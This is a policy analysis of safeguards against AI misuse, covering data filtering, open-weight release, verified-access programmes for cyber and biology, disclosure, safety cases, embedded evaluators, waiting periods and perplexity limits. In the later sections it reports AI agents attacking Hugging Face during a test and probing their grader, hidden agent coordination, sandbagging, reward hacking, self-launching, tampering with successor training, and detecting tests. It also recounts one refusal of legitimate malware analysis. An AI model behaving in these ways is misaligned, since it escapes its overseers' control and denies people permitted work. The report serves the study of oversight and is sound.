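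Filtered models also kept their protection when the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated encyclopedia articles. This matters because ordinary users may accidentally remove safeguards when they fine-tune models for their own work. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, quickly stopped working after the same fine-tuning. The likely reason is that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model, where further training can bring it back, whereas a filtered model never learned it.

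However, 10,000 steps is not much work. Each of the group's attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which many organisations could afford, and a longer one would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. The harmless dataset and tests they used cost their original makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous collection would presumably require rarer expertise. This is plausible for an amateur, but a government weapons programme could already have both the experts and the documents.

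The filtered models also performed well when the researchers gave them the relevant passage, as a search tool might, because filtering doesn't remove a model's ability to use text it is given. Circuit breaking prevented this better, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at once. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the passage may not need the model much. This is truer of an isolated fact than of an experiment that requires someone to interpret dozens of papers.

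Filtering training data seems to work much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exact scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or obey harmful requests can develop without any particular text. When other researchers removed toxic language from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into using it than unfiltered ones. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering would also do little to stop an AI agent from pursuing aims of its own. It might also hinder defensive work in cybersecurity, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

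This experiment used small models that had not been trained to hold conversations, and the group tested them only with multiple-choice questions. It can't show whether a frontier model could use the chemistry and biology that remained to work out some of what the filter had removed. Frontier companies do filter their data. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists filtering among five current safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues found that by 2025 none of these companies had disclosed precisely what they removed or how they had tested the results, so outsiders could not tell whether the filters worked.

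### Why open weights are the hardest case

Most of these controls depend on someone keeping control of the material. IBBIS can refuse an applicant, and the makers of DNA screening software could send their customers a fix. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who gets them or fix the copies people have already downloaded. Data filtering is especially valuable for open models because it is one of the few safeguards that stay with every copy.

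Licences can forbid dangerous uses, but they are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. One company's caution may achieve little if another releases a similar model. In 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4's weights private and warned that the model might help with weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure the ability to help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check before release.

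*Beyond the Binary* proposes to tier the release of open-weight models by how safe their developers can show them to be. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but was still useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank already restrict access to trusted users. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without receiving the weights. The most dangerous models might not be released in any form. Government AI safety institutes would help develop the thresholds and tests, and developers would apply them before each release.

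The verified download is the weakest part of this plan. Each approved researcher gets a complete copy, so a single leak could turn a restricted release into an open one. A medical database has the same problem, but whoever finds a leaked model can also use it to carry out tasks. Sandboxes avoid this because the weights stay with the provider. However, someone has to pay for the computers and staff, and the provider can withdraw access from a researcher whose findings it dislikes. If a sandbox only lets researchers send questions and read answers, they learn little more than an ordinary customer would. If it also lets them inspect and fine-tune the model, they can do much of the work that now requires open weights, but the provider has to make sure that no one copies the weights out.

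Safety research would lose a great deal if open weights disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues could test how well safeguards survive fine-tuning only because they had full control of the weights, and they released their models so that others could study how missing data changes a model internally. The Microsoft team used open-source design software to find the flaw in DNA screening. That case can support either side, because the same openness made the flaw a threat. Closing those tools might have delayed an attacker but might also have delayed the repair.

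Researchers outside the richest countries would probably lose most from restrictions on open models. *Beyond the Binary* reports that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These figures show how widely people use open AI tools, but few of those projects would need a model dangerous enough to restrict. The loss would grow if the most useful models also became the most dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too risky for any open tier, and that most of the world might then have to do without them.

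## Controls on who may use a capable model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name and argued that it controls misuse better than withholding parts of a publication. People who receive only some of a model's files usually have either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they published the model without the code that made it produce text. Anyone who found substitute code online could then run the whole chatbot.

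OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was an early example of structured access. Approved developers used it through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case and could change the rules. At the time, it wanted to stop developers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3. By the end of 2022 it was offering such a chatbot to the public, so a provider's view of what is safe can change quickly.

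These rules on use would do little if users could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning or copy its abilities by distillation. Shevlane therefore wanted providers to approve each modification and cap the number of requests.

### From a request to an answer

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed a way to decide what each user may receive:

1. The user proves who they are and where they work. An outside company checks their work email address, and an authorised person at the institution confirms that they belong to it.
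2. A classifier sorts the model's answer by hazard. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity count as high-risk, and nearly everything else as standard.
3. The system compares the user's credentials with the hazard. Anyone may receive a standard answer, only verified users may receive a high-risk one, and nobody may receive a clearly harmful one.
4. The provider logs high-risk use. If the classifier is unsure, the model keeps answering but the provider reviews the exchange afterwards.

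A vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so does someone who wants to alter the virus to escape the immune system. Under Wybitul's scheme, a verified virologist who asked a model for this information would get it, while an unverified user would learn which credentials they needed.

A classifier much weaker than the model it monitors may miss a disguised request. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model by training a small module to hold the specialist virology knowledge. The system would check the user's credentials whenever the module became active. Nobody has shown that this works in a large language model, but providers could use ordinary classifiers in the meantime.

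### Why filtering by content alone works badly

As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, the text of a request may not reveal whether its purpose is harmful. Legitimate users also far outnumber attackers, so most of the people that even an accurate filter blocks are legitimate users.

In a hypothetical case, 10 of a model's 1,000,000 users are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious users but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter will probably catch all ten attackers, but it will also block about 10,000 legitimate users, so only about one in every thousand people it blocks is malicious.

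Now suppose the provider verifies 90% of the legitimate users and exempts them from the filter. About 100,000 legitimate users remain unverified, and the filter wrongly blocks about 1,000 of them. Without verification, the filter's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% to block as few. But the remaining errors all affect people who could not get verified, such as students, hobbyists and staff of little-known institutions.

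Stolen credentials can undo much of the benefit. When all ten attackers face the filter, an average of 0.1 get through. If one of them steals a verified account or already works for an approved institution, that attacker is certain to get through, and the average rises to about 1.1. Providers therefore need to keep monitoring verified users and protect their accounts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*, unauthorised users have already gained access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity.

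The illustration is also based on only one decision per user. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, wrongful refusals probably cluster on certain subjects, so most users would rarely get one, while security researchers and virologists would get them often.

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes one such refusal. Its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help analyse malware that searched computers for Claude Code's own files. Claude Code refused and linked to a programme through which security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

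### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised that programme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
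| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its business registration number and describes its security work. Red Team applicants also need evidence of expertise, such as professional certificates or published research. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test. The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for the Specialized tier. Some actions, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, remain forbidden to everyone.

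Members of the Defense tier must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. A stolen key would therefore stop working within a week, though that may be long enough for an attack. From 15 December 2026, these members may not use API keys at all. The two higher tiers also require background checks, which should help against dishonest employees. A security company needs separate approval to use the models for its customers, who may see only finished results and may not prompt the models themselves.

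By default, Anthropic keeps a record of members' use, and people review requests that its automated systems flag. This intrudes on researchers, because a security team's requests may describe unrepaired flaws, and Anthropic, which sells its own security products, may compete with the team whose work it can read. Shevlane thought that providers could monitor use in ways that protect privacy. Anthropic plans to let some organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but someone would still have to read the flagged requests. Organisations that are already exempt from data storage can take part without leaving a record, so Anthropic has less evidence if one of them misuses the model.

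Verification reduces wrongful refusals, but Anthropic warns approved members that its filters may still block permitted work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Who got access to Mythos

The programme's top tier grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and large technology companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, as well as more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security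 groups.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it favours large, well-known organisations. A small country's only hospital network could never reach that scale, however badly it needed help.

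Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* gives the Financial Times' list of countries in the expansion of access: India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight in Europe. All but India are rich, and none are in Africa or Latin America. Foreign members' access also depends on the US government, which in June ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

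The Defense tier has since broadened access to individual researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software, who can join on a paid plan. They still need an accepted ID and enough money to use the models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The Red Team tier remains hard for small firms to join, because they must have at least a year's business registration and two certified testers if they lack a recognised accreditation.

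In reply to the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, Shevlane argued that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody any say over how others use it. The people who gain most may also already be powerful. For example, an employee who could download a workplace surveillance system still couldn't use it on their boss. This is a good answer to the claim that open release automatically spreads power, but it is less help to a researcher who has been turned away by a company and needs a way to challenge the decision. Shevlane suggested that an independent body could host models and decide who may use them, and Anthropic has also said that such a body might eventually be the best place for Glasswing's work.

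### What Glasswing's members found

The largest figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Anthropic thinks the full effect is at least five times larger. Outsiders can't check the total or the estimate because partners rarely publish the flaws in their own code.

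Some individual results are easier to believe. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers of both projects have fixed the flaws. Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos and released repairs for them. Those repairs are better evidence of a benefit to users than a count of discoveries.

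Anthropic's partners have also reported that the work is faster. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), one analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in twelve days, which the firm said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Nobody ran the slower review to check the firm's comparison.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

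Outsiders can see more of the work on open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it finds there. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects by May 2026. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 that the model had rated as serious, and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them.

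This was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes quickly enough.

The difference had grown by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Just 15 of those fixes had appeared since September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) suggests slow human review is one reason. In October, Anthropic said its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

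VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it also has a commercial interest in this debate. Its count seems to cover Anthropic's open-source scans and to leave out most repairs that partners made to their own products. VulnCheck also found 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. That is about twice the number of recorded fixes, so the record probably misses some repairs. Attackers had used only two of these flaws, perhaps because the flaws were of little use to them or because defenders dealt with them first.

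Anthropic's newer scanning service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much worse than would be expected from the 90.6% figure. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Curl may be unusual, since experts have examined its code for years. Still, the service moves the work of checking from Anthropic to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

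These results suggest that managed access is useful but incomplete. Giving defenders a model first helps only if they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. For open-source software, funding maintainers might now reduce the danger more than giving another hundred companies access.

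### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both Daybreak and Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute tested both companies' models on a simulated attack that takes experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. The two programmes began about five weeks apart and controlled access to nearly the same capability, but their admission rules differed, so an applicant rejected by one company could apply to the other.

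In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak Blue offers general models adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that can find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them. New partners included Accenture, IBM and Sophos.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for how often each model complied with a set of defenders' requests. The general model complied with 1.5%, the same model under the Daybreak Blue tier with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. TechRadar could not verify these figures. Blue's result is low for a tier that OpenAI recommends to most defenders, so the requests presumably came from the riskiest part of their work. If so, Blue gives defenders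 who need that kind of help almost no benefit.

OpenAI's most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, has tighter limits. In August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra could plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to loosen the safeguards for more defenders through Daybreak.

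Some of Daybreak's users are public bodies, which makes their results easier to check. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, Ukraine's digital ministry and the cybersecurity agencies of the European Union, France, Germany and Poland. The EU agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes exist for all four. Poland's response team, CERT Polska, used them to help find six flaws in network equipment from MikroTik. Six is far fewer than Anthropic's 129,000, but MikroTik released fixes and CERT Polska, an outside body, confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

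Subsidies might reduce exclusion. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support to organisations that protect essential services around the world. A hospital with no security staff needs the training and support at least as much as the model. It is too early to know how much of the money will reach organisations like this.

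### Verified access in biology

Anthropic has a comparable programme for biology, but there is much less public evidence about it. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that lets approved organisations use Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The public model, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with cyber and biology safeguards added. Approval under the cybersecurity programme does not remove the biology safeguards.

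The entry lists no members and includes no results. Results would also be harder to measure than in cybersecurity, where defenders can count repaired flaws. A verified biologist might use the model for years before producing a medicine. An answer about a virus would remain useful to an attacker long after the provider closed the account, so biology programmes have less chance to correct a mistake and more reason to check people carefully before giving them access.

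### Telling governments and defenders early

Managed access assumes that someone has already recognised a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that a "finder", such as an AI company or an independent researcher, report evidence of such a capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies, which would investigate and prepare countermeasures.

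The procedure borrows from the way researchers report software flaws. A flaw report goes to one maintainer, who repairs one program, but the response to a report that a new model can break into a whole class of industrial controllers might involve hundreds of operators. Under the proposal, companies would also report capabilities that could help defenders, and would accept reports from outside researchers. Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements.

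This seems worth doing even for people who oppose limits on release, because it gives defenders more time without stopping anyone from using a model. But a central collection of reports on dangerous capabilities would attract spies, and a coordinator that warned too many people could help spread those capabilities. The proposal also covers only the United States, although the operators who need a warning may be anywhere.

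Companies already share some information early by agreement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers early versions of the classifiers meant to block jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses before and after Anthropic released the models, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the classifiers.

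The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* reports that after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent discussion. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that regulators around the world needed to assess the threat quickly. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials and given the UK AI Security Institute access, but British banks were still waiting for access.

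According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, President Trump was expected to sign an order creating a federal process for sharing flaws found by AI with critical institutions before the models became public. The White House reportedly postponed the signing at the last minute, after the technology industry and Trump himself objected.

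## Conditions on training and internal use

Customer checks don't address the risks a model poses before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside tests could not have caught the problem. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, also warns that a model in internal use might set itself running without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

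Much of the danger depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and what staff do when they see something worrying. Evaluators cannot learn this by testing the model alone.

The period before release matters more as companies use AI for more of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If a model with a hidden fault helps to build its successor, it may pass the fault on, and deciding later not to release the first model would not prevent that.

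### If-then commitments

Most companies that place conditions on their own work use if-then commitments. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability and, if the model has it, stops work unless a particular safeguard is in place.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Only a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to such harm, also requires safeguards during development.

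A commitment like this fails if the test misses the ability. A model that deliberately underperformed on a test of its skill at breaking into computers might never trigger the safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI was still working on tests for this behavior, called sandbagging. The company also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the commitment.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now depends on Anthropic's lead as well as on the danger of the model. Because the leading American companies are so close together, Anthropic might seldom have to pause.

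The argument for the change is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may achieve little. But a promise that lapses whenever competition is close gives little protection when companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

Karnofsky suggested that critics look at how often a company updates its framework and whether it settles the questions it left open, rather than focus on the lack of rigour. By this standard, revision is healthy, and Anthropic's new policy added regular risk reports. But the policy also weakened the consequence of lacking a safeguard, which is different from correcting a badly chosen test.

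### Amodei's five principles

Amodei now wants legislation, which a company could not drop when it became inconvenient. His November essay proposes five principles:

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** These would apply at the start of training and again at the start of internal use.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Companies would test their models, and outsiders would check the work.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
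4. **Speed limits on recursive self-improvement.** A waiting period would delay the use of each new model in building the next.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The industry would slow the growth of capability more generally.

An assessment before training can cover how the company will protect the weights, what tasks it will train the model on, who will monitor the run, and what would make them stop it, but it can't reliably describe the model's abilities. An assessment before internal use can also include test results.

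Zvi Mowshowitz supports independent audits of these assessments. He has found the companies' existing risk reports enlightening and sometimes very alarming, but he thinks a reluctant company could probably satisfy any reporting requirement with an uninformative document. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and has a separate policy that it uses itself.

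He similarly worries that a law requiring testing might change little, because the major laboratories already test their models before release and let outsiders test them too. An audit would have more effect if the law specified in advance which findings would stop a training run or keep a model out of internal use.

### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give good reasons to believe the danger is small before work continues. Under an ordinary test, work continues unless someone finds a danger.

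Large reinforcement-learning runs are a sensible place to require one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI showing that, as training continues, models can increasingly follow the grader's preferences over users' instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seemed to be trying to learn how their scoring program worked.

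OpenAI describes its new outside assessments as a complement to its own safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine there:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The company would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

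A safety case for a powerful agent would need to establish something like these claims. The others depend heavily on the claim about detection, because a record with no attempts means little if the monitors would have missed them. If OpenAI had written a safety case from its monitoring records in June 2026, before it noticed its agents' message board, it might have concluded that the agents were properly isolated.

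Timing is another difficulty, because most of these claims concern a model that already exists. Before a run begins, the developer has to argue from earlier models and smaller runs. It could then update the case during training, using saved copies of the model called checkpoints. If a new checkpoint behaved in a way the developer had ruled out in the case, it would have to stop training until it could explain why.

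Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on how outsiders should try to find flaws in a safety case before a model's first use. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expects current alignment checks to become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. Safety cases could therefore become harder to make for the models that most need them. Requiring one anyway would amount to a halt until researchers found better methods.

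### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check whether the evidence in a risk assessment or safety case is true. The Indian Express reports that under Amodei's proposal, they would verify that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly criticise a redaction as long as it doesn't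 reveal what was redacted.

These terms are fairly strong, and METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress, published a month later, shows that METR can publish findings that worry people outside the company. But Anthropic chose its own evaluator, and its other partnerships are more limited. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

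Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin the work. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

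The terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

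Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of an outside team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

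Apollo also may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor during a training run. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

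OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz is glad that credible organisations are doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but he agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

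Evaluators need time and staff as well as better access. Even with full access to a company's records, they may be able to read only a small part of them. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

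### What a waiting period would do

Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. According to The Straits Times, he reasons that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

How much a required wait slows a company depends on how long the company takes to develop each model. Suppose it needs 120 days of research and training per model and does nothing during the wait. A 60-day wait would raise the total to 180 days, so the company would progress at 120/180, or 67%, of its former pace. With a 14-day wait it would progress at 90% of its former pace, and with a 90-day wait at 57%.

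The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model, losing only the extra speed of the new one. If the new model made research twice as fast as the old one did, 60 days of work with the old model would equal 30 days with the new one. The company would then need another 90 days with the new model, so the generation would take 150 days instead of 120, which is 80% of the former pace. If the new model made research only 20% faster, the same wait would reduce the pace to 92%.

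| Wait | Pace if no work is done | Pace if the new model doubles research speed | Pace if it adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60 days | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| 90 days | 57% | 73% | 89% |

The smaller speed-up may be closer to present conditions. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help, but that estimate covers AI help in general, while a waiting period takes away only the newest model's advantage over its predecessor. At the smaller speed-up, a 14-day wait would slow Anthropic by about 2%.

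A waiting period would matter more if AI research accelerated. If a generation took only 30 days and no work happened during the wait, a 60-day rule would cut the pace to a third. Even if older models kept working, the rule would limit recursive self-improvement, because each model would have to wait 60 days before it could help build another. This would allow at most about six generations a year, each built with help from the one before. A 14-day wait would allow about 26, so it would constrain self-improvement very little.

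The wait should also give people time to examine the new model. Two weeks is short for this, given that Transluce's review at OpenAI will take six weeks and Apollo's four months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for a review like Transluce's, but not for one like Apollo's. Anthropic's rule might not delay a company that already spends two weeks testing each model before using it.

As Lotz reports it, Anthropic's wait applies to research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, so staff could apparently use a new model immediately for security or alignment work. This exception is sensible because the delay is meant to let such work catch up, but research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable. A law would need to specify who decides which projects must wait, and whether the wait also applies to checkpoints saved before training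 ends.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A waiting period controls how quickly a company may move from one model to the next, but doesn't limit how capable any model may be. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed capability thresholds instead, which companies would agree not to cross until they could demonstrate sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants the condition for crossing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

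This is an if-then commitment shared by the whole industry, so it needs a measure that everyone can use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that it did not see in training and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possibility. If it gave the tokens that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

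log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score, and can be understood as the number of equally likely tokens the model is, in effect, choosing among.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

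Small improvements in score can therefore accompany large changes in ability. But Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He sees this as a reason to set limits by perplexity, because a limit would apply even to dangers nobody had thought to test for. It also means any particular limit would be partly a guess.

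Perplexity has an advantage over the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty because it would also reflect the effect of better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure for many possible schemes to slow development.

Mint's *Explained* lists four defects of perplexity scores that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, ever smaller gains will represent larger leaps in ability. The score also leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers.

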